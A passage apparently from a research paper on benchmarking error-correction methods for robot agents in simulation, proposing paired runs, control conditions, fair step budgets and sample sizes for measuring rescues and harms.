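Deliberately introduced errors may also poorly represent the mistakes agents make while exploring. Moving a robot into the wrong corridor changes its position but not its memory. A robot that went there by itself may have wrongly concluded that the kitchen lies that way, and a correction then has to change that belief as well as the robot's position. A more realistic test would run the agent until it makes its own mistake, save the state of the simulator and the agent's memory, and test corrections from there.

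Simulators also provide information that no robot has. For example, the failure score of Darabi and colleagues needs the true distance to the goal. Retry in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* uses a recording of the same task without the disturbance, and the benchmark has access to the disturbance's timing. The best solution is to let the evaluator use anything the simulator provides, but give the correction method only the robot's sensor readings and the agent's own outputs. Tests with a perfect trigger are still useful if researchers label them clearly, because they show how much a repair could achieve if the robot could always detect when it needed one.

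The number of runs is a harder objection to answer. Ten agents and ten methods make 100 pairs, which would take 50,000 runs at 500 episodes each. Some pairs are impossible, because not every agent has a list of frontiers to prune or activations that researchers can change. For the rest, a benchmark could test each method on a small panel of reference agents. With three agents, each new method would add only three sets of runs, and researchers could compare every method against the same uncorrected runs.

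*LIBERO-Pro2.0* did something similar by testing its interventions on 5 of its 17 policies. But if the panel had left out OpenVLA-OFT, pausing would have appeared to help every policy. Some methods also need new training for each agent. Jeong and colleagues retrained their rewording method for a second robot-arm model, and success in simulation rose from 32.5 to 40.6 per cent. A panel therefore allows methods to be compared, but it doesn't show that they will work on other agents.

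### What a correction track would report

The track would run the base agent and the corrected agent on the same episodes. When the correction method first triggers, the simulator could duplicate the run, then continue one version with the correction and one without it. Everything before the trigger would be identical, so any difference in outcome would come from the correction or from chance. Repeating both continuations several times would show how much chance contributes.

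A run on a real robot can't be copied, but an evaluator could decide at random, each time the trigger fires, whether to apply the correction. If the operator in the trials by Makowski and colleagues had done this, the results would have shown how often the robot escapes without steering.

For each pair of agent and method, the track would report rescues, harms, false triggers and missed triggers, as in the example. It would also need to report:

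- added time, including the time the monitor takes when it does not intervene;
- episodes in which a collision occurs only with the correction, and those in which one occurs only without it;
- metres saved in successful episodes that become shorter, and metres added in those that become longer.

The last of these matters because many corrections aim to shorten routes, which a method can do without turning any failure into a success. If a method saves 20 metres in one episode and wastes 15 in the next, an average would hide the loss.

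Both versions of the agent should have the same total budget. In *Recova*, the recovery program can take over after the main policy has used up its steps, and the episode counts as a success if the program finishes the task. A fair comparison would give the main policy those extra steps too.

Simple controls would show whether the correction itself causes a gain. The evaluator could keep the method's trigger but replace its correction with a pause, a plain retry or a random change of direction. If a plain retry at Method A's triggers turned 10 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, most of A's benefit would come from a second chance. Retrying can also do harm, and *LIBERO-RECOVER* notes that models that keep repeating failed actions often make things progressively worse. The random control is worth running even when it seems certain to do worse. Zhang and colleagues found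 that, for the smallest robot, random turns avoided obstacles more often than their learned turns.

A further control would trigger the same correction as often as the monitor does, but at random moments. If the results were just as good, the monitor would be adding nothing.

Measuring harms takes a larger sample than measuring rescues, because a useful method should cause few harms. If a method breaks two of 60 successes, the observed rate is about 3 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be above 10 per cent. To be reasonably confident that a method like A breaks fewer than 5 per cent of successes, an evaluator would need more than 400 episodes that the base agent completes on its own.
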